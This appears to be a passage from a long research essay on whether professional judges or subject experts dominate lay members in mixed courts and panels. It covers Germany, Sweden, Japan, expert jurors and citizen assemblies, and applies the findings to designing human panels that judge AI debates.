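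Machura found that lay judges' individual tendency to defer had only a limited effect in both surveys. Deferential lay judges participated less in Frankfurt, but not in Bochum. In the administrative courts, deferential lay judges voiced dissenting opinions less often, and lay judges from eastern Germany were more inclined to defer. These findings are compatible with status characteristics theory, which concerns a group's shared expectations rather than individual timidity. They suggest that choosing bolder lay members would not be enough to make a mixed court equal.

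### When lay members speak up

Lay judges differ widely in how much influence they report, and some of the reasons are within a court's control. Machura used a statistical analysis of the administrative survey to find out which lay judges had managed to uphold an opinion that differed from a professional's. Years of service, sex and formal education made no significant difference. Success was more common among lay judges who:

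- were younger
- had read at least part of the file
- voiced different opinions more often
- generally found that the court's decisions matched their expectations
- felt that the presiding judge gave them enough opportunity to state their views
- felt that the professional judges accepted them

Two of the courts also had significantly lower success rates than the others. Local culture matters in criminal courts too. Machura describes the Bochum court as friendly to lay judges, with a slightly family-like atmosphere, while professional judges in Frankfurt were more likely to focus on finishing cases quickly.

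The last two items on the list suggest that a good presiding judge can reduce domination. Machura and Rennig (2021), in *In the Name of the People*, similarly conclude that lay members are most active in deliberation when the presiding judge accepts them as partners with equal rights. But these are the lay judges' own accounts, and the causation may also run the other way, since a lay judge who has just won an argument is likely to remember the presiding judge as fair and the discussion as open.

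The fourth item shows that lay members had less success when their opinions were far from the court's usual decisions. They could adjust a decision that was already close to what they wanted, but changing its direction was much harder. This is a serious weakness in a panel that is supposed to bring in different values, because the members with the most unusual perspectives may also have the least influence.

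A sense of injustice can encourage lay judges to speak up. In Machura's survey of administrative courts, lay judges were more likely to voice a different opinion when they thought that the court had treated a party unfairly or that the expected outcome was unjust. Baderschneider also found this in administrative courts, but Machura did not find it in the Bochum and Frankfurt survey. The evidence is too mixed to be sure, but lay judges may intervene mainly when something seems badly wrong and leave ordinary cases to the professionals. If so, a low rate of disagreement would understate their value as a safeguard.

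Hans and colleagues suggest that researchers compare ways of strengthening lay participation, such as having lay members meet by themselves before deliberating with the judges. If Rennig is right that Schöffen need to agree at the outset, a separate meeting could help considerably, because each would learn whether the other shared their doubts.

### Does agreement show domination?

Members of a mixed court can also agree simply because they have seen the same evidence. The American jury offers a comparison, since the judge does not take part in its deliberations. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided cases that juries had tried. Judge and jury agreed in almost three-quarters of them. Disagreement was most common when the evidence was evenly balanced, and the juries were more lenient. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*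 (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2004) found essentially the same rate of agreement almost fifty years later.

Professionals and citizens can therefore agree in most cases without influencing each other's deliberations, so an agreement rate of 75% on a mixed court would not show domination. Mixed courts have much higher rates, but partly because they hear different cases. American courts settle most guilty pleas without a jury, whereas a German mixed court still holds a hearing when the accused confesses, and its members would be expected to agree about guilt in such a case. German prosecutors and judges also remove weak cases before trial.

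A rough calculation shows how much this filtering would have to explain. Suppose lay members and judges disagree in a quarter of contested German cases, as in the American study, and never in the rest. For the overall disagreement rate to be 4.5%, the middle of Glöckner and Landsberg's range, 18% of cases would have to be contested (0.045 ÷ 0.25). If more were contested, the evidence alone would not explain why the members agreed so often. The calculation mixes two countries and two kinds of question, so it should not carry much weight.

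Agreement also depends on who sits on the bench. German lay judges tend to be well educated, middle-class and in their fifties or sixties, and their values may be close to those of a typical judge. Hans and colleagues add that courts often reappoint lay judges whose background and attitudes are similar to the professionals'. A court that chooses its lay members this way will get more agreement even if no one dominates the discussion, but less of the outside perspective that lay members are supposed to bring. Randomly selected citizens would probably disagree with the professionals more often at the start, so the German rates may not apply to them.

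The mixed courts of Córdoba, Argentina, raise the same problem. Eight citizens sit with three professional judges, and the presiding judge votes only to break a tie. María Inés Bergoglio found that more than three-quarters of their verdicts were unanimous, but Hans and colleagues say it is unclear whether the professionals' influence was proper or undue. When the members disagreed, the citizens tended to be more lenient than the judges, as American juries were.

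A better test would record each member's opinion in private before the deliberation and compare it with the final vote. If lay members and judges changed their minds equally often, the high rate of agreement would not suggest that judges dominate. If lay members did nearly all of the changing, researchers would still have to ask whether better reasons had persuaded them. To find out, they could have the professional chair the discussion in some groups but not in others, and see whether the same arguments persuaded as many people. Such a test could check Rennig's claim that a lone judge usually wins while a lone Schöffe usually gives in.

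### Evidence from verdicts in France and Sweden

Researchers can also study how verdicts change when a court's lay membership changes, as they could in France. Since January 2023, courts of five professional judges throughout the country have tried most crimes that carry fifteen to twenty years in prison, which used to go to assize courts of three judges and six citizens. Hans and colleagues note that Belgium moved most serious cases to professional courts in 2016.

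Conviction rates in the two kinds of French court are not directly comparable, because the new courts mostly try rapes while the assize courts still try murders, and the evidence in rape cases is often very different. A fair comparison would follow the same offence from before the reform to after it and allow for changes in how prosecutors choose their cases.

Sweden provides stronger evidence. A Swedish district court normally has one professional judge and three lay judges nominated by political parties. *Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2019) studied the court in Gothenburg, where lay judges were assigned to cases effectively at random, so cases with a lay judge from a particular party should have been similar, on average, to cases without one. If the professional judge decided everything, the lay judges' parties would make no difference to the verdicts.

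Lay judges did affect verdicts in Swedish courts. Defendants with Arabic-sounding names were more likely to be convicted when the bench included a lay judge from the Sweden Democrats, a far-right nationalist party. Convictions in cases with a female victim rose when it included one from the Left Party, which calls itself feminist. These lay judges also drew the votes of more centrist members towards their positions.

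Anwar and colleagues found signs that members who had already been outvoted would switch their votes to make the decision unanimous. This doesn't change the result, but it removes the disagreement from the record. It may help explain why other research found that Swedish lay judges rarely disagree with the professional, even though they affect the outcome. Researchers who count only recorded dissents will therefore underestimate both conflict and lay influence.

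The Swedish result does not carry over directly to Germany. In Sweden three lay judges sit with one professional, compared with two Schöffen in Germany, and political parties nominate the Swedish lay judges, who may therefore be more used to arguing for a position. But the Swedish result does show that a presiding professional does not always control the verdict. The lay judges' influence in Gothenburg was also worrying, because a defendant's chance of conviction depended partly on which parties' nominees happened to be sitting that day.

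## What happened when Japan put citizens on the bench with judges?

Until May 2009, panels of three professional judges tried Japan's most serious crimes alone. Since then, six citizens have sat with them and voted on both guilt and the sentence, so researchers can compare the courts' decisions before and after the change. Crime rates, defence work and victims' rights in Japan also changed in those years, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the Swedish study, where lay judges received their cases effectively at random.

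Johnson and Vanoverbeke examined the reform's first ten years in *The Limits of Change in Japanese Criminal Justice* (2020). They think the reform improved how trials work but left most outcomes as they were. Among the improvements, courts now rely more on courtroom testimony and less on written statements, and defence lawyers can see more of the prosecution's evidence.

### What reformers wanted and critics feared

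According to *Harsh Judgment* (2019), a nippon.com article, many legal scholars and some judges saw Japan's 99.9% conviction rate as a sign that the courts were unbalanced and wanted juries back. In 1985 Hirano Ryūichi, a leading legal scholar, argued that juries or lay judges could correct the system's serious flaws, although he had doubts about both. Japan adopted the mixed bench as a compromise.

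Japanese prosecutors have long avoided charging anyone a court might acquit, so most weak cases never come to trial. A conviction rate that high therefore does not prove that judges convict innocent people.

The government also hoped to strengthen support for the courts. Under Article 1 of the lay judge law, the purpose of including citizens is to promote public understanding of the justice system and confidence in it, which the reform could do without changing any verdicts. But confidence was already high, at 77%, compared with 51% in South Korea and 45% in Spain when those countries introduced juries.

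Critics expected the judges to control the citizens. Research on mixed courts in other countries supported this expectation, as did Japan's jury system of 1928 to 1943, under which judges could override verdicts they disliked. But Weber argues in *The New Japanese Jury System* that this fear has obscured another aim of the reform, which was to keep verdicts and sentences consistent, predictable and broadly in line with the Supreme Court's idea of justice. If Weber is right, officials intended some of the continuity that critics count as failure.

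### Did mixed courts acquit more people?

In the three years before the reform, judges convicted 99.4% of defendants charged with the kinds of offences that mixed courts later tried. From May 2009 to the end of 2018, the mixed courts convicted 99.1%. Acquittals therefore rose from about one defendant in 167 to one in 111, and reached one in 63 between 2016 and 2018.

Drug cases account for much of the rise. Johnson and Vanoverbeke report that methamphetamine trafficking made up only 7.9% of the trials in those ten years but 39 of the 99 acquittals. The mixed courts convicted 11,429 defendants in the same period, which gives these approximate rates:

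| Charge | Defendants | Acquittals | Acquittal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine trafficking | about 910 | 39 | 4.3% |
| All other offences | about 10,620 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Total | 11,528 | 99 | 0.9% |

In non-drug cases, the mixed courts acquitted defendants about as rarely as professional judges had before 2009. The comparison is inexact because the pre-2009 acquittal rate of 0.6% includes drug cases.

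Many people accused of smuggling drugs say they did not know what was in their luggage. The court then has to infer what they knew from facts such as who paid for the flight and how they behaved at customs. Professional judges tend to build a series of inferences from these facts, while citizens seem readier to acquit if they doubt one of them. Judges have heard the same excuse many times, which may help them recognise a lie or may make them miss the occasional courier who is telling the truth. A higher acquittal rate does not show which group is more accurate.

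The citizens' votes may not explain the whole increase in acquittals. Defence lawyers have become more assertive, and more suspects use their right to silence, which is easier now that police record interrogations. The reform encouraged many of these changes, so it could have led to more acquittals even if the citizens never outvoted a judge.

Prosecutors also charged a smaller share of the homicide cases that reached their offices, down from 57.0% in 2006 to 28.2% in 2017. Johnson and Vanoverbeke attribute this to caution about how citizens might vote. Senior prosecutors reply that charge rates were already falling before 2009. Johnson and Vanoverbeke answer that prosecutors adjusted to what they learned from mock trials, which began soon after the legislature passed the law in 2004.

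The figures give the prosecutors some support. The charge rate for all crimes had already dropped from 57.6% in 2000 to 50.0% in 2004, before anyone could have learned much from the mock trials. For rape causing injury or death, which mixed courts try, the rate fell by 26 percentage points between 2006 and 2017. For ordinary rape, which professional judges still try alone, it fell by about 25 points between 2005 and 2014. If fear of lay judges were the main cause, the rate should have fallen much further for the crime that mixed courts try. That fear better explains the change in homicide cases, where the charge rate halved while the rate for all crimes fell by only about five points.

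More cautious charging should have produced fewer acquittals, because the weakest cases would no longer reach court. If the mixed courts were hearing stronger cases than judges had heard before, even a small rise in acquittals could mean that the mixed courts demanded noticeably better proof. Planners had also predicted about 3,000 trials a year, but prosecutors charged only 1,122 people with eligible offences in 2017, in large part because crime fell. The robbery rate alone dropped by 76% between 2004 and 2017.

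### Did sentences change?

Average sentences for rape, sexual molestation and assault causing injury became harsher, but by months rather than years. Johnson and Vanoverbeke found that average sentences for homicide, robbery, arson and methamphetamine trafficking were almost the same as before.

Citizens may have thought that judges were too lenient with sexual offenders. But in 2008 Japan also gave victims the right to take part in some serious trials, where they can question witnesses and give their opinion of the case. This too led to somewhat harsher sentences, especially for sexual offences. Because the two reforms came so close together, comparing sentences before and after 2009 cannot separate their effects. Researchers could learn more by looking at sexual offences that professional judges try alone. If sentences rose just as much for those offences, the citizens' votes would be a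 less likely explanation.

Mixed courts were slightly more likely to suspend a prison sentence and place the offender under supervision, so citizens were not harsher across the board. This was apparently because lay members had more faith in rehabilitation than judges did.

When prosecutors asked for the death penalty, courts imposed it in 68% of cases between 2010 and 2018, compared with 66% in the last years before the reform. The increase looks much larger if the baseline is the whole period from 1980 to 2009, when the figure was 56%. Prosecutors also asked for the death penalty about half as often after 2009, so the remaining cases may have been the most serious ones.

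The clearest sign of independent lay opinion was that mixed courts sometimes imposed longer sentences than prosecutors had requested. They did so 48 times between 2010 and 2013, but only nine times between 2014 and 2017. A fall in the number of cases explains little of this drop, because the rate also fell, from about 7.4 to about 1.8 such sentences for every 1,000 people charged with eligible offences.

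### How the courts kept sentences in line

In July 2014, Japan's Supreme Court ruled in the case of two parents whose abuse had killed their infant daughter. Prosecutors had asked for ten years in prison for each parent, but a mixed court in Osaka had imposed fifteen. The Supreme Court reduced the sentences to ten years for the father and eight for the mother. It held that a mixed court could depart from past sentencing practice only if it gave concrete and convincing reasons.

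The judiciary had already been trying to influence sentencing in other ways. It sent memos to courts, built a searchable database of past sentences, and encouraged mixed courts to follow norms based on practice before the reform. In 2012, its training institute published a manual on how to deliberate about sentences. A judge can show the lay members a graph of sentences from similar cases and ask where the present case belongs. Johnson and Vanoverbeke cite mock-trial research by Masahiko Saeki and Eiichiro Watamura in which lay participants tended to follow the graph and the judges instead of keeping their original opinions.

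Prosecutors and defence lawyers can search the database too, so they can challenge a misleading choice of cases. This is an advantage over the German practice, in which a presiding judge can describe the usual sentence from memory. But if the standard comes from sentences that professional judges chose alone, citizens who follow it will reproduce the judges' earlier values.

Judge Yoshimitsu Gōda has defended the framework as the product of countless cases, and thinks it would be irrational to discard that experience. Fairness is also a good argument for it, because an offender should not spend several more years in prison just because the lottery picked six unusually severe citizens. When appeal courts have changed the mixed courts' sentences, they have mostly reduced them. In the first nine years, mixed courts sentenced to death four people who had each killed one victim, and appeal courts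 reduced three of those sentences to life imprisonment.

Appeal courts have been more willing to defer to mixed courts on guilt. In February 2012, the Supreme Court restored the acquittal of a man accused of smuggling methamphetamine in tins of chocolate. A mixed court had acquitted him, but the Tokyo High Court had reversed the verdict. The justices held that an appeal court could not overturn a verdict merely because it read the evidence differently. It had to show specifically why the first court's findings were unreasonable in light of logic and experience.

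Even so, high courts overturned ten of the 99 acquittals by the end of 2018, compared with only 17 of the 11,429 convictions. Johnson and Vanoverbeke take this as evidence of a conservative judiciary. The contrast probably exaggerates the bias, because many convicted defendants had confessed and had no reason to appeal the verdict, while prosecutors could choose to appeal the acquittals they thought weakest. But ten reversals is still a lot when sixty courts together produced about ten acquittals a year.

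The Supreme Court therefore protected citizens' judgment more firmly on the facts than on punishment, even though judges have a weaker claim to special expertise on how much punishment a crime deserves, which is partly a question of values. The demand for consistency explains the difference. Two courts can reach different verdicts because they heard different witnesses, but very different sentences for similar crimes look arbitrary.

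### What happens in the deliberation room

A former lay member who discloses secret deliberations can face a fine or imprisonment, so researchers study mock trials. District courts held many of these in the years before the reform. They used real judges and lawyers, but the outcome did not affect a real defendant.

#### Who talks to whom

Fujita (2009), in *Necessary Conditions for Active Civilian Participation in Japanese Courts*, analysed videos and transcripts of two mock deliberations from 2006, one on the island of Hokkaido and the other on Shikoku. In each, three professional judges and six citizens decided whether a man had been an accomplice in a robbery. Fujita counted every remark and noted who made it and to whom.

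In Hokkaido, the chief judge made or received 610 of the 631 remarks directed at a particular member. The citizens made 275 of these remarks, all but seven of them to the chief judge. In Shikoku, the chief judge made or received 380 of 495 such remarks, and the citizens directed about 70 of their roughly 170 remarks to someone other than the chief judge. Some of the citizens left their seats and acted out the crime together.

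The citizens in Hokkaido spoke more often. One of them made 91 remarks, almost twice as many as any other lay member. But Fujita saw on the video that the chief judge kept trying to talk this citizen out of a dissenting opinion. The panel eventually reached the conclusion the judge had defended, while the Shikoku panel reached one that its chief judge had not expected. Counting how much citizens talk can therefore mislead about their influence, since someone who disagrees with the chief judge may have to speak repeatedly just to defend a position.

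Older research on small groups suggests that who talks to whom also affects the quality of decisions. Groups that communicate through one central person solve simple tasks quickly but do worse on complicated ones, because too much information has to pass through that person. Their members also tend to be less satisfied. When people can speak to one another directly, they can correct mistakes that the central person has missed.

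Two panels are too few to show that the chief judge's behaviour caused the difference. Fujita chose them for their contrast, and the citizens were employees of companies that cooperated with the courts. The Shikoku panel also spoke in a western Japanese dialect, which may have made the conversation feel less formal. Fujita describes the evidence as anecdotal and calls for experiments. Fujita's later experiments, which Johnson and Vanoverbeke cite, found that lay members were at a disadvantage in discussion when missing the pretrial process left them with less information about the case.

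#### One issue at a time

Japanese panels often work through a list of issues, settling each one before moving to the next. This makes a complicated case easier to follow, helps the judges write a reasoned judgment, and prevents the group from voting early and then defending its first impressions. But the judges and lawyers decide the main issues before the citizens join the case, so a citizen who thinks the important question is missing has to depart from the plan to raise it.

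Voting on each issue separately can also produce a verdict that most of the panel rejects. Suppose a nine-member court has to decide whether a man accused of arson started the fire and whether he was sane at the time. Three members answer yes to both questions, three think he started the fire but was insane, and three think he was sane but didn't start it. Each question gets six yes votes. If the court simply combines the answers, it convicts him, although six members think he should be acquitted.

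A final vote on guilt would reveal the problem. The members would then have to decide whether to trust their answers to the separate questions or their overall conclusion, and whoever chooses the voting method could in effect choose the verdict.

#### How judges respond to opinions

Morimoto (2025), in *The Reality of Deliberations in Japanese Saiban-in Trials*, studied exchanges in which a lay member states an opinion and a judge replies with a question. Judges and citizens differed in how they evaluated the prosecution's and defence's claims, how they connected an opinion to its reasons, and the order in which they wanted to discuss things. The judges' questions and requests for confirmation guided the citizens towards the judges' own approach.

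Suppose a citizen says the accused must have planned the attack because he seems like a cold person. The judge might ask, "Which piece of evidence makes you think he planned it?" This is a fair question, because a court should not convict somebody for seeming cold. But the citizen also learns from it that impressions do not count until they can be tied to a particular exhibit or witness. After a few such exchanges, the citizen may start to leave out anything that cannot be tied to one, including a sensible doubt that is hard to put into words.

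A judge may also restate what a citizen has said, which can clarify a vague comment but can also slightly change the meaning. If the citizen accepts the restatement out of politeness, the panel goes on to discuss the judge's version.

This influence is subtler than the pressure Fujita saw in Hokkaido, and harder to classify as domination because some of it consists of good reasons. Morimoto interprets the questions as the judges' way of dealing with the difficulty of leading a mixed discussion. In a discussion published by Keio University, Tokyo District Court judge Ishida praises the lay members' enthusiasm and sincerity but notes that some may feel bewildered when they have to give personal opinions to people they have just met. If the judge says nothing, those citizens could end up with no influence.

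### Why satisfied citizens may still have little influence

Most former lay members say in surveys and at press conferences that they felt able to speak their minds, but some disagree. Johnson and Vanoverbeke report complaints about judges who talked too much or steered the panel to a conclusion they had already reached, and a few citizens felt they were there only for show. Others described the judge as a facilitator who brought them "back on track" when they wandered from the subject, though whether this helped depends on who decided what was relevant.

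Like the German surveys, these answers show how judges treat citizens but not whether the citizens changed any decisions. The citizen in Hokkaido who spoke 91 times could truthfully have reported plenty of opportunity to talk. Most lay members also serve in only one case, so they can't compare its deliberation with any other.

*Lay judges and the hesitant shift in Japan's criminal trial culture* (Vanoverbeke, 2025) combines Supreme Court surveys and statistics with interviews and testimony from former lay members. Vanoverbeke finds that professional judges manage their courts to preserve harmony and avoid dissatisfaction, which may also keep citizens from participating more actively and critically. If he is right, high satisfaction and low influence can have the same cause, because a judge who patiently explains everything and smooths over disagreements gives citizens a pleasant experience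 but few occasions to challenge the court.

Former lay members do not seem eager to open their deliberations to outsiders. In a survey by the Supreme Court's General Secretariat, nine times as many respondents thought the duty of confidentiality was necessary as wanted it reduced. This is understandable, since secrecy protects them from journalists and angry relatives of the accused. It also protects judges from criticism of how they led the discussion.

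### Different choices in Taiwan and South Korea

According to *Citizen Participation in Criminal Trials*, Taiwan's judicial authorities proposed a citizen jury in 2012 that would only advise the judges, and tested it in mock trials at several district courts. After the 2016 presidential election, they replaced this plan with a mixed bench much closer to Japan's. Citizens began sitting in real cases in 2023, so Taiwan does not yet have a ten-year record to compare with Japan's.

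South Korea kept the advisory model, in which the jury gives its opinion on the verdict but the professional judges can overrule it. Korean citizens have less formal power than Japanese ones, whose votes help determine a binding result. But researchers can see and count the cases in which Korean judges reject the jury's opinion. A Japanese court announces a single decision for all nine members, so an outsider cannot tell whether the citizens persuaded the judges, gave way to them, or agreed with them from the start.

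## Does the pattern hold when the professionals are subject experts?

The comparison between mixed courts and a panel for AI debates is weakest on what the professionals know. A professional judge is an expert in law and procedure, usually chairs the deliberation, and in Germany has read a file that the lay members have not. An acoustics engineer judging a debate about supersonic flight would be an expert in the matter under dispute. She would not have to chair the deliberation, and she would read the same transcript as everyone else.

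An expert who does not chair the discussion would lack several of the advantages that professional judges have in European mixed courts. She could not decide who speaks next or announce that the group has agreed, and she would have no right to make the first proposal. But she would still have her status, and experts with the same training might agree with one another before the discussion begins.

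A subject expert's knowledge would also cover more of the dispute than a judge's does. A Schöffe who accepts the judge's account of the law can still decide whether a witness was lying, but a citizen who accepts the engineer's account of noise, sleep and flight paths has much less left to decide. Subject experts could therefore influence the result more than judges do, even with less control over the discussion.

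### Lay judges who know the subject

German youth, commercial and labour courts seat lay judges for their experience. They are "lay" only in that they do not judge for a living, and on a debate panel they would count as subject experts. Machura (2016), in *Civil Justice*, gives the example of a dispute over rented farmland, where the professional judge knows the letter of the law and lay judges from the farming community know how farmers use such land. Hans and colleagues describe similar arrangements elsewhere. Croatia and France require relevant experience for juvenile cases, and Norwegian judges may appoint expert lay judges in complex cases of economic crime.

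Professional judges tend to respect these expert lay judges more than other lay judges, as status characteristics theory predicts, and Machura notes that even some opponents of lay participation approve of them. Honorary judges in the commercial courts also participate actively in hearings and deliberations. However, they have read the case file, which Schöffen in the criminal courts usually have not, and a manager has prestige outside the courtroom, so it is unclear how much of their standing comes from their expertise.

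In these courts, subject knowledge raises the standing of lay judges who would otherwise rank below the professional judge, so it makes the bench more equal. On a debate panel, the experts would already have higher status than the citizens, so their subject knowledge would probably make the panel less equal. Evidence that professional judges listen to expert lay judges therefore suggests that experts on a debate panel would be heard, but also that the citizens sitting with them might not be.

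Machura cites research finding that even expert lay judges in labour courts sometimes regarded the professional judge as the superior expert. They may have been right, since labour disputes depend partly on legal rules. A debate panel would have no separate body of law to give its chair similar authority over the experts.

#### Experts from opposing sides

Half of the lay judges in a German labour court represent employers and half represent workers. The legislature chose this arrangement because it accepts that both sides have legitimate interests in how labour law develops. On a bench with one professional and one lay judge from each side, the professional has the deciding vote whenever the lay judges disagree.

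A debate panel could use the same device with the roles reversed. For example, one engineer who has worked for airlines and another who has worked for residents' groups could sit with several citizens. When the engineers disagree, their votes cancel out and the citizens decide. The citizens would also hear a qualified person challenge each technical claim. This protection fails when the engineers share an assumption, such as that people soon get used to noise.

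Full employment tribunals in Britain similarly combine a legally qualified judge, who chairs the panel, with two other members, one with experience on the employers' side and one with experience on the workers' side. All three have equal votes, so the other two can outvote the judge even on a point of law, but nearly all decisions are unanimous. As in the German criminal courts, agreement alone does not show that the judge dominates. In 2012, the government made it normal for judges to hear unfair dismissal claims alone, although experience of workplaces seems especially useful in these cases.

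### The doctor on the mental health tribunal

Patients held against their will in an English psychiatric hospital can ask a mental health tribunal to release them. A judge chairs the panel, and the other two members are a psychiatrist, known as the medical member, and someone with other experience of mental health care. The tribunal is closer to the proposed debate panel than a criminal court is, because the subject expert has a vote but does not chair.

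For many years, the medical member also examined the patient before the hearing. One person therefore collected evidence, explained it to the other two members and then voted on it. Genevra Richardson and David Machin criticised this arrangement in *Doctors on Tribunals: A Confusion of Roles* (2000). The patient's lawyer can question the hospital's psychiatrist at the hearing, but not a psychiatrist on the tribunal who interprets the patient's condition for the other members during private deliberations.

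The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar problem in *D.N. v. Switzerland* (2001). The only psychiatrist on a Swiss panel had interviewed the patient and told her before the hearing that he would propose rejecting her request for release. The court held that she had good reason to doubt his impartiality. In England, a 2014 rule change reduced the number of cases in which the medical member has to examine the patient.

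An expert on a debate panel would have nobody to examine, but she could still give the citizens evidence of her own in private, where neither debater could answer it. The engineer might remember a figure for the pressure at which a sonic boom breaks windows. If the figure is out of date, the AI system that could have corrected it would have no chance to do so. The expert would be speaking unopposed, as the AI does in a consultancy, but she would also have a vote.

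### Experts on ordinary juries

English courts used to choose some jurors for their private knowledge. *Judging What Jurors Know* (Cox, 2026) describes juries of guild members who decided trade disputes in fourteenth-century London, and juries of merchants who later heard commercial cases. Courts also summoned skilled people to advise them directly. By the nineteenth century, they normally called experts as witnesses before an ordinary jury, so the other side could challenge expert opinions in open court.

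Experts have since returned to American juries as ordinary jurors. Most states once excused doctors, lawyers and members of certain other occupations from jury service, but more than half now have no automatic exemptions, according to Diamond's *Embedded experts on real juries*. A jury can therefore include a nurse who was drawn by lot like everyone else but knows more about the evidence than the other jurors do.

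#### The Arizona recordings

Researchers can almost never watch a real American jury deliberate. In the 1950s, Kalven and Zeisel's research team recorded several civil juries. A judicial conference heard one of the tapes, and the uproar led to a ban on recording federal juries. Diamond (2006), in *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare*, describes the one large exception. A court in Pima County, Arizona, allowed researchers to film fifty civil trials and the deliberations that followed.

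Shari Seidman Diamond, Mary Rose and Beth Murphy used these films to study jurors with relevant expertise. Post (2005), in *Dealing with Jurors' Expertise*, reports an early finding from the project that 22% of the jurors had a background in work related to the evidence. Civil juries in Arizona usually have eight members. If each member independently had a 22% chance of having such a background, about 86% of juries (1 − 0.78⁸) would include at least one person with relevant experience. The real proportion may well be different, because far more people have useful experience of car repairs than of bridge design. But a random draw brings in a good deal of expertise, and the organisers of a debate panel would need to decide what to do about a citizen who turns out to know the subject, such as a pilot judging a debate about flying.

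Diamond and her colleagues also surveyed 167 experienced trial lawyers and asked 128 judges and lawyers to assess examples of how expert jurors behave. Lawyers often keep such jurors when they could remove them, and some successful lawyers welcome them. The researchers concluded that courts should not routinely exclude expert jurors, because this would undo part of the recent progress towards more varied juries. They reached this conclusion by weighing benefits against risks, so it could hold even if expert jurors have more influence than other jurors.

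#### When an expert juror is wrong

Two cases that Post discusses show what can go wrong. In 2000, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, threw out a guilty verdict for criminally negligent homicide. Two of the jurors were nurses, and they had given the others their professional opinions on how blood loss affects the body, a question on which expert witnesses had testified at the trial. The court thought the other jurors would probably defer to the nurses over the evidence and their own judgment, although it had no measurement of how much they had deferred.

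In a California death penalty case, a law enforcement officer on the jury told the other jurors that the absence of a juvenile record from the evidence proved nothing, because such records are sealed. He was mistaken about the law, and no lawyer was in the room to correct him. The California Supreme Court found the error harmless. The case is still a useful example, because the subject was close to his own work and the other jurors had little reason to doubt him.

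According to *The Problem of the Expert Juror*, flawed expertise may be less dangerous in a witness than in a juror, because a witness has to face cross-examination and rebuttal. New York addresses this by telling jurors with professional expertise to keep it out of deliberations. Post quotes Diamond's objection that jurors could not obey such an instruction, and that it would be undesirable even if they could. Cox goes further and argues that judges should find out what jurors already know before deciding whether to admit an expert witness, and should let more knowledgeable people serve.

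Gary Carlson, a Wisconsin judge whom Post interviewed, distinguishes between assessing testimony and giving it. He would let a doctor on the jury tell the others that a witness's account of a bullet wound is impossible because the spleen is on the other side of the body. The distinction is reasonable in theory, but the doctor's remark is itself an untested statement of fact. Tom Munsterman, who directed a centre for jury studies, suggested allowing jurors to ask questions during the trial, so that a juror with medical training could ask the expert witness to explain a doubtful treatment. In an AI debate, an expert on the panel could put her objection to both debaters before deliberation, and the citizens would hear the replies.

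#### Expertise and the chair

A 1992 study by Diamond and Jonathan Casper, as summarised in The Jury Expert (2010), offers some evidence on how much influence experts have when somebody else leads the discussion. In the study, jurors who had taken a statistics course were more likely than others to become the foreperson, the juror who leads the deliberation. Forepersons with this training seemed especially influential, while those without it seemed no more influential than any other juror. Among jurors who were not forepersons, the training made no difference to perceived influence.

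If this result applied to subject experts, giving the chair to somebody else would remove much of their advantage. But a statistics course is far less impressive than a career in acoustics, and people can misjudge who has influenced them. The study also suggests that groups tend to put knowledgeable members in charge when they are free to choose, so anyone who wanted a panel to have a neutral chair would have to appoint one rather than let the members decide.

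### Citizens and politicians in Ireland and Brussels

Several political assemblies have mixed randomly selected citizens with elected politicians. The politicians may not know much about the subject, but they have high status and a lot of practice at arguing. These assemblies can therefore help show whether people with these advantages dominate when they do not chair.

Ireland's Constitutional Convention met from 2012 to 2014 to consider changes to the constitution, including same-sex marriage. It had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair. Members talked at small tables, where trained facilitators tried to give everyone a chance to speak, and voted by secret ballot. Leaving the chair aside, a majority needed 50 of 99 votes. The citizens had enough votes to win on their own, but the politicians needed at least 17 citizens to join them even if they all agreed.

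David Farrell, Jane Suiter and colleagues studied the arrangement in *The Effects of Mixed Membership in a Deliberative Forum* (2020) and found that including politicians had little effect on the quality of the discussion or its results, although the politicians were slightly more liberal than the citizens. This result is more encouraging than most from mixed courts. The citizens' two-to-one majority, the facilitators and the secret ballot may all have helped, but we can't tell from one assembly which mattered most.

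The Irish result is more reassuring about the influence of status than about the influence of knowledge. A citizen can easily discount a politician's view of same-sex marriage as the party line, and may feel that her own view is just as good. She would find it harder to discount an engineer's statement about decibels, and doing so would often be a mistake.

Since 2021, the regional parliament in Brussels has run deliberative committees, each made up of 45 randomly selected residents and 15 members of parliament. The first considered 5G mobile networks, where people disagree about both the technical evidence and the acceptable level of risk. The two groups write recommendations together but vote separately. The residents' vote is secret and advisory, while the members of parliament vote in public and make the final decision.

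The citizens outnumber the politicians three to one, which may protect them during the discussion but cannot help them if the politicians reject a recommendation in the final vote. Under a rule of concurrent majorities, by contrast, either group could block the other. One advantage of the separate votes over Japan's single verdict is that anyone can see where the two groups disagreed.

### Who is an expert on a contested-value question?

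So far, "expert" has meant someone who knows the relevant facts. On a contested-value question, a person can have an excellent command of the facts and also have values that most people do not share. Guerrero (2021), in *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, calls such people interested experts. They belong to groups that meet three conditions:

- Members are much better than most people at answering certain questions, or at identifying what matters to the answer.
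- They tend to have distinctive interests, preferences or values on the subject.
- Other people do not have to share those values in order to be rational or moral, or it is at least controversial whether they do.

Guerrero describes a biochemist who works on the safety of genetically modified crops and campaigns for rules that would permit them, because she believes they can reduce world hunger. Guerrero also describes two people who know a great deal about guns, one of whom campaigns for stricter gun laws while the other opposes them. An organiser who could seat only one of these two would be choosing that person's values as well as their knowledge, even if he looked only at qualifications.

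Excluding everyone with strong opinions would not solve the problem, because people often become experts in subjects they care about, and the exclusion could remove some of the best-informed candidates. Guerrero considers jury selection's treatment of interested experts one of the legal system's central mistakes about knowledge. He judges an institution mainly by whether it acts on true beliefs, and by that standard a knowledgeable person can be valuable despite having an interest in the outcome.

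But Guerrero's argument concerns cases where the law has already set the standard. He assumes for the sake of argument that the legal conditions for removing a child from a parent, for example, are morally sound, and asks how a court can find out whether those conditions are met. In a debate about a contested-value question, the standard is part of the dispute. His reasoning therefore supports having interested experts on the panel to get the facts right, but it doesn't support giving them a special say in how much quiet a faster journey is worth.

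#### The case for moral experts

A panel might instead look for an expert in values, such as a moral philosopher. Peter Singer defended the idea in *Moral Experts* (1972). A philosopher has practice in detecting bad arguments, understands moral concepts and theories, and can think about moral problems full time. Singer argued that it would be surprising if these advantages didn't make her more likely to reach a sound conclusion than someone without them.

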